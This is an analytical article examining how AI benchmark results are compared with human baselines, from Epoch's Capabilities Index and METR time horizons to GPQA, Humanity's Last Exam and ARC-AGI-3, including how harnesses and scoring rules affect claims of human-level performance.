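Another approach starts with AI systems and adds people later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and predicts the score as

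score(*m*,*b*) = σ(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The number *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If *α* is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%. Because many benchmarks have models in common, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

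The numbers alone don't show how models compare with people. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a March 2026 post by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to add that comparison by treating groups of people as if they were extra models. The Lab sorted human scores from earlier publications into groups and fitted each group's capability with the same formula used for the models.

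| Group | Capability | When AI reaches it | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | Crowd workers on two tests |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | Four tests, with a single PhD student on one of them |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | Two groups of experts on one science test, and an estimate for another test |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given | Combined solutions on a mathematics test, and agreement between experts on a finance test |
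| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) | One mathematician on one test, and the best player on a geography test |

All the dates come from a straight line fitted to the capabilities of the three leading models at each time, so they don't mark the days on which a particular model overtook a group. Two of the dates still agree well with the release dates of models of similar capability. The skilled generalist is just below Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and the domain expert is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which first appeared in March 2025.

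The human positions are much less certain than the dates make them seem. "Average human" means crowd workers and other non-specialists, and one of its two scores comes only from workers with at least a high-school education who had passed a qualifying test. The committee's mathematics score pools the teams' results, crediting every problem that at least one team solved. Its finance score measures how often experts agreed with one another rather than how well they would do on the test.

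The top performer's position depends heavily on the 90% that a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored on a set of competition problems. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab applied that score to the hardest problems in the set, although it came from problems of all difficulty levels. This probably places the top performer too high. The description of the group also mentions Fields Medal mathematicians, but none of the listed scores comes from one.

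The forecast's 95% interval, from May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out uncertainty about where the top performer belongs on the scale. The crossing dates imply that the leading models gain about 0.8 units a year, so a half-unit error in that placement would move the forecast by about seven months, which is further than the interval extends in either direction.

The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the Lab included. It removed eight of the 38, including ARC-AGI-1, because their designers had made them easy for people and hard for AI. With those benchmarks included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert, because non-specialists had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which AI did badly, while specialists had taken difficult science tests. When the Lab filled in some missing scores by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever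 average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average human.

Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable for measuring technical and scientific ability, and the Lab limits its main claims to that. But it also removes many of the tests on which ordinary people had the biggest advantage, and restoring the eight benchmarks changes the result. "AI passed the average human in December 2022" is therefore a claim about a few technical tests rather than human ability in general.

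One reader objected that the claims can't be true in any broad sense, since average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The Lab replied that experts took those tests and scored lower than the leading models, but that matching experts on closed questions doesn't mean a system can replace them. Both points can be true, because a job includes ambiguity, long projects and other people, which such tests leave out.

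The post's account of the leading systems is out of date. GPT-5 was the strongest model in its data, and the Lab judged that AI could not yet match elite human performance. The Lab named FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as one of the hardest benchmarks. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

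### Human working time as the unit

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, bases its scale on human working time instead of groups of people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour.

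Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted time horizons fairly well, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale. Their formula is

time horizon in minutes = e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>.

On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which gives a time horizon of just under four minutes, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives about three hours. METR's own figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

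Time is easier to interpret than a capability of 2.65, and it has no built-in maximum, although the available tasks limit how long a time can be measured in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Romero and colleagues add that the people who supply the times are a very specific group, and that the measure doesn't yet cover a wide range of cognitive tasks.

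A time horizon also doesn't measure what share of people a system matches. Proofreading a long report and finding a fault in a database may each take a competent person an hour, but many more people can proofread. A system that succeeds at each task half the time has a one-hour horizon on both, though it may be worse than most adults at proofreading and better than nearly all of them at finding database faults. And because the usual horizon requires success only half the time, a system with an eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to someone who reliably finishes a day's work.

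Fewer people may be able to do longer tasks. ADeLe's volume scale is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and it has the highest of the recalibrated bases, with about 32 times fewer people succeeding at each further level. But some of the people tested may have run out of time, since UK Biobank allowed two minutes for 13 questions. Someone who failed a long question might answer it easily in ten minutes, so the base of 32 can't be used to convert hours of work into a share of the world's population.

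## Average, expert and best scores on question-answering benchmarks

Most claims that AI has reached human level rely on the human baseline for a single benchmark, rather than on a world-population scale or human working time. The baseline may come from ordinary people, specialists or the best person tested. Some benchmarks have no human baseline.

| Benchmark | Human score | Where it comes from | AI score |
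|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 68% average, 94% best | Raters who did the tasks | 93% (June 2024) |
| MMLU | 34.5% for crowd workers, about 90% for experts | Measured for crowd workers, estimated for experts | 92% (September 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | Just under 70% | People with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | 95% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | Nobody measured it | About 38% (early 2026) |

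### Early claims of superhuman reading

Many early claims of superhuman language ability came from reading tests. In SQuAD, the test-taker reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and marks the words that answer a question. Tedeschi and colleagues found that the best systems outscored people by 8.3 percentage points on the first version of SQuAD and by 4.1 on the second, where people ranked 30th on the leaderboard.

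For the first version, the researchers collected at least three people's answers to each question. They treated one as the human attempt and scored it against the others. If one person selects "Paris" and the others select "the city of Paris", the first answer is correct but doesn't count as an exact match. A system trained on thousands of these answers can learn which wording people usually choose. The workers who answered the questions also had little reason to take care, since they earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions every two minutes. The second version allowed a minute per question, paid $10.50 an hour and used the majority answer as the human attempt, which may partly explain why the systems' lead over people was smaller.

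Some SuperGLUE questions have a wrong official answer, and others have no clear answer. Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen whether "line" means the same thing in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". Eleven said yes, which is the official answer, and 14 said no.

An earlier study of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, kept only the questions on which all five human annotators agreed. This shifted the gap between people and systems by an average of more than three points in people's favour. On some tasks the systems did worse on these clear questions than on the full set, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the answer key. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that the claims of superhuman performance were unfounded. They add that their evidence doesn't prove people were better either, because nobody had run a fair comparison.

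### The average rater and the best rater

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from more than 400 contributors, gives the average and best human rater scores for each task. In *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues describe the raters as a team of experts who did the tasks themselves. The raters were not experts in every subject, and the researchers ask how to count the score of someone who can't program on a task about computer code. The average rater's score therefore doesn't represent the average adult or the average specialist.

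Google's *PaLM* paper (2022) reported that its model exceeded average human performance on BIG-bench. The model's average score over 58 of the tasks was higher than the average rater's, but the average rater still did better on 35% of those tasks.

*Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun, Scales and colleagues, 2022) introduced BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average rater. The average rater scored 67.7% and the best rater 94.4%. When the researchers prompted the models to write out their reasoning before answering, PaLM scored 65.2% and beat the average rater on 10 tasks. OpenAI's Codex scored 73.9% and beat the average rater on 17 tasks, but its overall score was still about 20 points below the best rater's.

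The 94.4% is the average of the top score on each task, so, as with a human pool's score, probably no one person achieved it. A model could therefore score below 94.4% and still outscore every rater overall.

In June 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.1% on *BIG-Bench Hard*, 25 points above the average human rater and about one point below the best. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers released a replacement, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, because leading models had near-perfect scores on many of the old tasks.

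### An expert score that nobody achieved

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%.

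Hendrycks and colleagues also estimate expert accuracy at about 89.8%, but they did not give the test to a group of experts. They looked up how well people at the 95th percentile do on the real exams behind the questions, which was about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no exam results, they made "an educated guess". The estimate is therefore less precise than its decimal place suggests.

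The estimate describes a team of specialists, with a strong medical candidate answering the medical questions and a strong law candidate answering the legal ones. One person would have to be near the top in all 57 subjects to match it. The standard within each subject is lower, because one candidate in twenty does better and the candidates are often students about to qualify, not experienced professionals.

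Guessing makes the crowd workers look more knowledgeable than they were. Each question has four options, so someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest should score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the crowd workers knew about 13% of the answers and the estimated experts about 86%. GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest model in 2020, scored 43.9%, equivalent to knowing about 25%. It outscored the crowd workers but was below the estimated expert level in every subject.

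Models improved faster than expected. In 2021, forecasters predicted a top score of 63.4% by June 2023. More than a year before that date, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported a score of 67.6% for DeepMind's Chinchilla. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 88.0% for GPT-4o, 90.8% for o1 and 92.3% for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

These scores are all within three points of an expert figure that is partly guesswork, so they can't show exactly when AI passed the experts. It is much safer to say that the models beat any individual on the whole test, because a doctor who excels at the medical questions must also answer questions on 56 other subjects.

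### Experts inside and outside their own fields

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) compares specialists' scores inside and outside their own fields. People who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the question writer's field scored 65%. Specialists from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

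Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a guide to AI benchmarks, gives those two percentages for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but they come from the larger set. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions because the specialists had generally got them right and most people from other fields had got them wrong. This guaranteed that the same specialists would score well on the subset and the outsiders badly, so a fair human score required testing new people.

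In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The report gives o1's score as 78% when the majority answer from 64 attempts was used for each question. Its average on a single attempt was 77.3%. OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat human experts on the benchmark, but cautioned that it was better than someone with a PhD only at some of the problems such a person would be expected to solve.

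Much of o1's lead came from physics, where it scored 92.8% on single attempts, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The announcement doesn't include expert scores for each field, so the chemists may have beaten o1 on the chemistry questions.

A chemist is an expert on only part of GPQA Diamond, which has 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology. A chemist who got 70% in chemistry and 34% in the other two fields would score about 51% overall.

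| Test-taker | Chemistry | Physics and biology | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chemist (assumed) | 70% | 34% | 51% |
| Perfect chemist (assumed) | 100% | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 60% | 51% |
| o1 | 65% | 89% | 77% |

GPT-4o scores about 20 points below the experts' average but matches the typical chemist on the whole test. o1 scores 12 points above the perfect chemist overall but 35 points below in chemistry. A system that is strong in every field can therefore pass every individual on the total score before it passes the best specialist in any one field.

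The 34% is probably too high for the chemists, because the Diamond questions are the ones that outsiders tended to get wrong. But some people know two of the fields well and would score higher than this calculation suggests.

The best systems now score far above the average expert. As of 1 September, the three highest scores in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) were 95.45% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 95.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.70% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

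A score of 95.45% corresponds to 189 correct answers out of 198. If all nine mistakes were in chemistry, or all in physics, the system would still score 90% in that subject. Nine mistakes in biology would leave it with only 53% there, so the total alone doesn't prove that it beats biologists. Beating the average expert by 25 points also doesn't show that it beats the best one, who could score close to 100% too.

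Test settings can matter when a model is close to the human score. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a reported score of 65%. A ten-point gap could change whether a model appears to beat a group of experts, but it would not bring one of today's leading systems down to 70%.

GPQA fixed several faults in SuperGLUE and SQuAD. Rein and colleagues used specialists instead of low-paid crowd workers, paid bonuses for correct answers and had other experts check the questions. The conditions still favored people, who could search the web while models often can't, so this difference doesn't explain why AI is now ahead.

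### A benchmark with no human score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including quantum mechanics, law and classical ballet. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

The organisers first tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models had failed, and human reviewers helped choose the final set from these. Early scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design.

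The low scores didn't show that the models knew less than ordinary people, because the questions had been filtered to remove ones that models could answer, but not ones that a particular group of people could answer. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so someone who knew nothing could score up to 4.8% on the whole test by guessing. GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that, but three of the four had been used to filter the questions, which removed many that they could have answered.

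*ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, puts the average score of human experts on Humanity's Last Exam at more than 90%. Phan and colleagues report no such result, and their audits make it doubtful. Reviewers from leading US universities checked samples of 200 questions and, after discussing disagreements with the authors, still disputed an estimated 15.4% of the official answers. If experts would lose marks on those questions, they could average at most about 85%, even in their own fields.

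One expert working alone might do worse than several working together. In a check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was 18% when several reviewers examined each question, but 25% when one expert's dissent was enough to count as disagreement. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer.

The question writers would together score close to 100%, because each question has at least one person who claims to know its answer. That score is for a pool of people and doesn't show how any individual would do. On average, each contributor wrote only two or three of the questions.

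Leelawat and Griffin put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% in early 2026. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Even so, 38% is very likely more than any one person would score without help. Mathematics is the largest subject, with 45% of the text-only questions according to *ReThinker*. A mathematician who solved 80% of those and nothing else would score 36%. Nobody has tested mathematicians on these questions, but few could solve that many, because the questions cover many specialised branches.

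Phan and colleagues say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not on its own show that a system could do independent research or count as AGI. "Expert-level" here means matching a different specialist in each of more than a hundred subjects, which no human expert can do. Above about 85%, a higher score may come partly from agreeing with disputed answers. The organisers have planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to correct errors and add new questions.

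## ARC-AGI: one benchmark, three human standards

Nobody has measured how well people do on Humanity's Last Exam, but more than 2,600 people took part in the main human studies of ARC-AGI. Their results provide three human standards: the average tester, the pool of all testers, and the median among those who finished. Whether AI has reached human level depends on the standard and, on the newest version of the benchmark, also on the software that connects the model to the test.

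### Grid puzzles: the average tester and the pool

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people, recruited online, on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, half of which form a training set and half a harder evaluation set. Most people received five puzzles and had no time limit, and about ten to twelve people tried each puzzle.

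| Attempts allowed | Average person, training set | Average person, evaluation set | Evaluation puzzles solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Across both sets, 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person within three attempts. The averages are less certain, because about a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

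The leading AI systems score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts per puzzle, far above the average person's 60.2% and slightly above the pool's 97.8%. The AI scores come from a different, semi-private set of puzzles, so the small lead over the pool means little.

*H-ARC* can't show how the best individual would do, because each person tried too few puzzles. A third of the people solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, but someone with an 80% chance of solving each puzzle would get five out of five about a third of the time. Better evidence comes from the two early testers who attempted 100 private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. The AI systems' 98.5% is half a point above the higher of those scores, though again on different puzzles.

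Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, with tasks in which several rules interact or apply in sequence. ARC Prize's results table makes it look easier for people, because it lists a "human panel" at 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out that the 98% is one person's score, while the 100% comes from a pool of people.

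The average tester's score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which puzzles are counted and how. Testers solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including those in puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. For the puzzles it kept, Chollet and colleagues give 66% when every attempt counts equally and 75% when they group the results by puzzle. Both figures seem to include an easier training set. On the 120 semi-private puzzles used to rank AI systems, the forum post estimates an average of 53% or lower, since about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. ARC Prize gives 60%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 95.0%, at least 20 points above all of these figures.

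The forum post also suggests that paying per solved puzzle in a fixed session lowered the human average, because it rewarded testers for skipping hard puzzles. These conditions probably explain only part of the gap, because the people in *H-ARC* had no time limit and still averaged just 60% within two attempts on easier puzzles.

Requiring at least two people to solve each puzzle, or at least one of its test grids, doesn't guarantee that the puzzle is easy for people. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still about a 26% chance that two or more of nine testers will solve it.

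People and machines also prepared differently for the puzzles. The human testers had a short tutorial, but ARC Prize suspects that the leading models have trained on many similar puzzles. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's number code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The high scores show that these systems solve the puzzles better than most people do, but they are weaker evidence about how well the systems handle something new.

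A correct answer doesn't show how the test-taker reached it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises studies that treat accuracy on such puzzles as a measure of understanding. If the largest shape moves in every example and is always red, a system could solve the puzzle by moving the red shape, but it would fail if the largest shape were another colour.

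### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and mouse clicks. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, BP35, gravity can pull the player upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

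ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any skill. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. It excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, and it didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer. Both exclusions may slightly overstate the ability of the people who turned up.

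ARC Prize's statement that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" applies to this pool of testers as a whole. Individual attempts usually failed. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

| Public game | People who tried it | People who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
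| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 (42%) |

Giving each game equal weight, so that lp85 doesn't count for more than the others, raises the figure to 45%. More than half of the testers completed the game in only six of the 25 games, and more than half failed in 15. A machine that also failed those 15 would have done no worse on completion than most testers. The other 110 games are private, and ARC Prize describes them as significantly harder for both people and AI, so the completion rate on them is probably lower.

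People outside the San Francisco sample have also solved the public games. In an independent study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) collected 144 successful playthroughs of those 25 games from 64 people recruited online. They included only successes, so their data don't provide a second completion rate.

### How ARC Prize scores a level

The score measures how few actions a system needs compared with people. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the system takes, the level score is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a cap. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

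Suppose the baseline is 30 actions. A system that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)<sup>2</sup>, or 56%, and one that takes 60 actions scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the baseline, here 150 actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%. An uncompleted level scores zero. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error, because otherwise a system that needed twice as many actions as people would still score 50%.

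Later levels count more. In a six-level game, the weights are 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so the first level makes up 5% of the game's score and the last 29%. If the level that scored 56% were the third, it would add 0.56 × 3/21, or 8 percentage points, to the game's score. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize gives two versions of the cap. The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that a level can score up to 115%, and ARC Prize gives the same maximum in its online documentation. But the equation in the paper is

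level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>,

which applies the cap before squaring and so allows 1.15<sup>2</sup>, or 132%. ARC Prize (2026) also gives 115% in the changelog of its testing software, so the equation is probably a mistake.

A game's score can't exceed 100%, but credit above 100% on some levels can make up for inefficiency on others. If the maximum for a level is 115%, a system that gets the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game can use about 26% more actions than the human baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the equation's version of the cap, it could use more than twice as many actions as the baseline. Under either version, a score of 100% doesn't require matching or beating the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize writes that it does. It did under the scoring at launch, when no level could score more than 100%.

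### From the second-best player to the median

The human baseline has also changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation replaced it with the median player on each level on 14 April 2026 and raised the cap from 100% to 115%.

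One reason was that the second-best player might just have been lucky. On at least one level, a wrong guess early on made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. The median is less sensitive to one or two unusually efficient runs. ARC Prize also raised the cap, because it found that people could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

Suppose five people complete a level in 18, 20, 26, 31 and 45 actions. The old baseline is 20 and the new one is 26. The change raises the score of a system that takes 26 actions from 59% to 100%, but it raises the score of a system that takes 100 actions only from 4% to 7%. The change therefore matters most for systems close to human efficiency, and no system was that efficient in April.

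ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The published AI scores changed by less than that. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.37% to 0.40%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient baseline can't lower a score, so something else must also have changed, perhaps which runs ARC Prize counted.

The new rule made no difference to the baseline on levels that only two or three people completed, because the median player was also the second-best. When an even number of people complete a level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two as the median, so the baseline is the second-best of two players and the third-best of four. With five players, it is also the third-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the final level, which has the greatest weight.

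### The median of those who finished

The new baseline is the median among first-time players who completed the level. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an AI system that plays these games, also defines it this way. The baseline excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so it is stricter than the median of everyone tested.

The game sp80 is an extreme case, because only two of its 12 testers completed it. The baseline for its last level is the slower finisher's action count, so a system that matches it does at least as well as 11 of the 12 testers, including the ten who never finished. The median action count for all 12 is undefined, because most of them never completed the level.

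If a share *c* of testers complete a level, a system that matches the median completer does at least as well as about 1 − *c*/2 of all testers. That is 79% when 42% complete the level, and the usual 50% on an early level that everyone completes.

The way testers were paid probably also made the baseline easier to beat. They earned money for completing games within a fixed session, so they had more reason to save time than to save actions, although some did restart levels to find a more efficient solution.

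momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that ARC Prize defines human performance as 100% without working out how the average person would score. The forum post's own estimate, read roughly from ARC Prize's graphs, is 40–80%. The public data allow a partial check, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For the five public games that exactly ten people tried, that limit averages 100% on r11l, 74% on ar25, 71% on vc33, 46% on ft09 and 44% on ka59. The mean of the five is 67%. The average tester can't have scored more than that on those games, and would have scored less if they used more actions than the baseline.

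The "100% for humans" and "below 1% for AI" that many people compared at launch measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people completed each game, while the AI score also depends on efficiency. Still, no plausible average score for the human testers would have been close to 1%, so AI was far behind people at that time by either measure.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

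A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. At launch, ARC Prize kept specially designed harnesses off its official leaderboard, arguing that they contain their designers' intelligence as well as the model's. It had found that on a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without that harness.

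Results on the public games are particularly hard to interpret, because designers can study those games in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a 100% score on them in July 2026 for a harness called Tycho. ARC Prize had already shown that a program can get 100% by replaying recorded human moves, so it doesn't treat public scores as evidence of progress towards AGI.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, which the public can't see, using two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

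| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. At low effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by about 80 points, while changing the effort never moved the Provider Adapter score by more than about three points. The best Provider Adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. Much of Astra's difficulty with the Standard harness evidently came from having to keep track of a long game through its own notes.

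It is debatable which score is the better comparison with people. The testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the Provider Adapter gives Astra a similar ability. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Under either harness, the model can reason for longer than a person with a 30-minute limit.

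The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies. OpenAI puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says in a footnote that Astra used the company's own harness, which changed two settings, and that the changes weren't designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Using Astra's Standard score instead would cut its lead from about 70 points to about 32.

ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize cautions that this setup measures the model and its tools together, whereas the human testers couldn't run code.

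### Which thresholds Astra reached

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% in its best run and almost certainly completed every level, which would match the human pool on completion. The levels of a game come in order, so a system that fails one also misses the last, which counts most. In the longest public game, which has ten levels, the last level is worth 18% of the game's score. If the 55 semi-private games are of similar length, missing the last level in just one of them would have kept the total below 99.7%.

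Astra was also more efficient than most people. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The 96% refers to levels that Astra completed (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*), but the run scored 98.6%, so it can't have missed many. Since the baseline is the median of those who finished, Astra comfortably passed the majority threshold for the people tested. The testers weren't a random sample of adults, but only severe sampling bias could reverse such a large lead.

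The 62.7% with the Standard harness is harder to interpret, because a system could get that score by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline but missing many of the later levels. The score is below the 100% that ARC Prize assigns to human performance. It may still be better than the average tester's, which could have been at most 67% on the five easier public games, even with no wasted actions.

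ARC Prize's results don't show whether Astra beat the best player on each level. The foundation records the fewest actions any first-time player took, but it compared Astra only with the median. If the median on a level is 26 actions and the best player took 10, a system that takes 13 would use half as many actions as the median and still lose to that player. The benchmark score wouldn't show this loss, because scores are capped at 115%, and using half as many actions as the median earns no more than using 7% fewer.

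Even those records combine the best results of different people, as a human pool does, so they wouldn't identify the best individual on the whole benchmark. Each tester tried only about six games on average, and nobody has a total score to compare with Astra's. To test the every-individual threshold, ARC Prize would need able people to play all 55 semi-private games for the first time.

Astra also fails any definition of human level that requires a machine to be cheaper than people. Its best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human tester at about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 if the person completed it.

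### What critics and ARC Prize make of the result

momom2 calls the launch claim "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. momom2 also objects that the squared penalty makes a system that is slightly less efficient than people look much worse than it is, and that the cap hides how far ahead a better system is, and concludes that the score shows little more than whether a system "matches best human or not". The criticisms of the penalty and the cap are fair, but the conclusion goes too far, because the baseline is the median of those who finished and a system can reach 100% without matching the best player on any level.

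momom2 also predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would become easy once models learned to build their own harness at the start of a task. Astra's results partly support this. Its score rose to nearly 100% when its reasoning carried over between moves, but OpenAI had to provide that feature, and Astra didn't do nearly as well with only its own notes.

ARC Prize had also expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could complete the games. ARC Prize now says that once leading models understand how a game works, they are usually about as efficient as people.

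People and machines can still solve the games differently when their efficiency is similar. Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they played, and compared what they said with the published records of several AI systems. People described a rule roughly, for example that an enemy "follows" them, in half of their successful playthroughs, compared with only 14% of successful AI runs. Some AI records gave exact distances and coordinates. Part of this difference may come from comparing speech with written notes. The AI systems also recognised rules before seeing them in action more often than people did, in 7–11% of cases compared with 4%.

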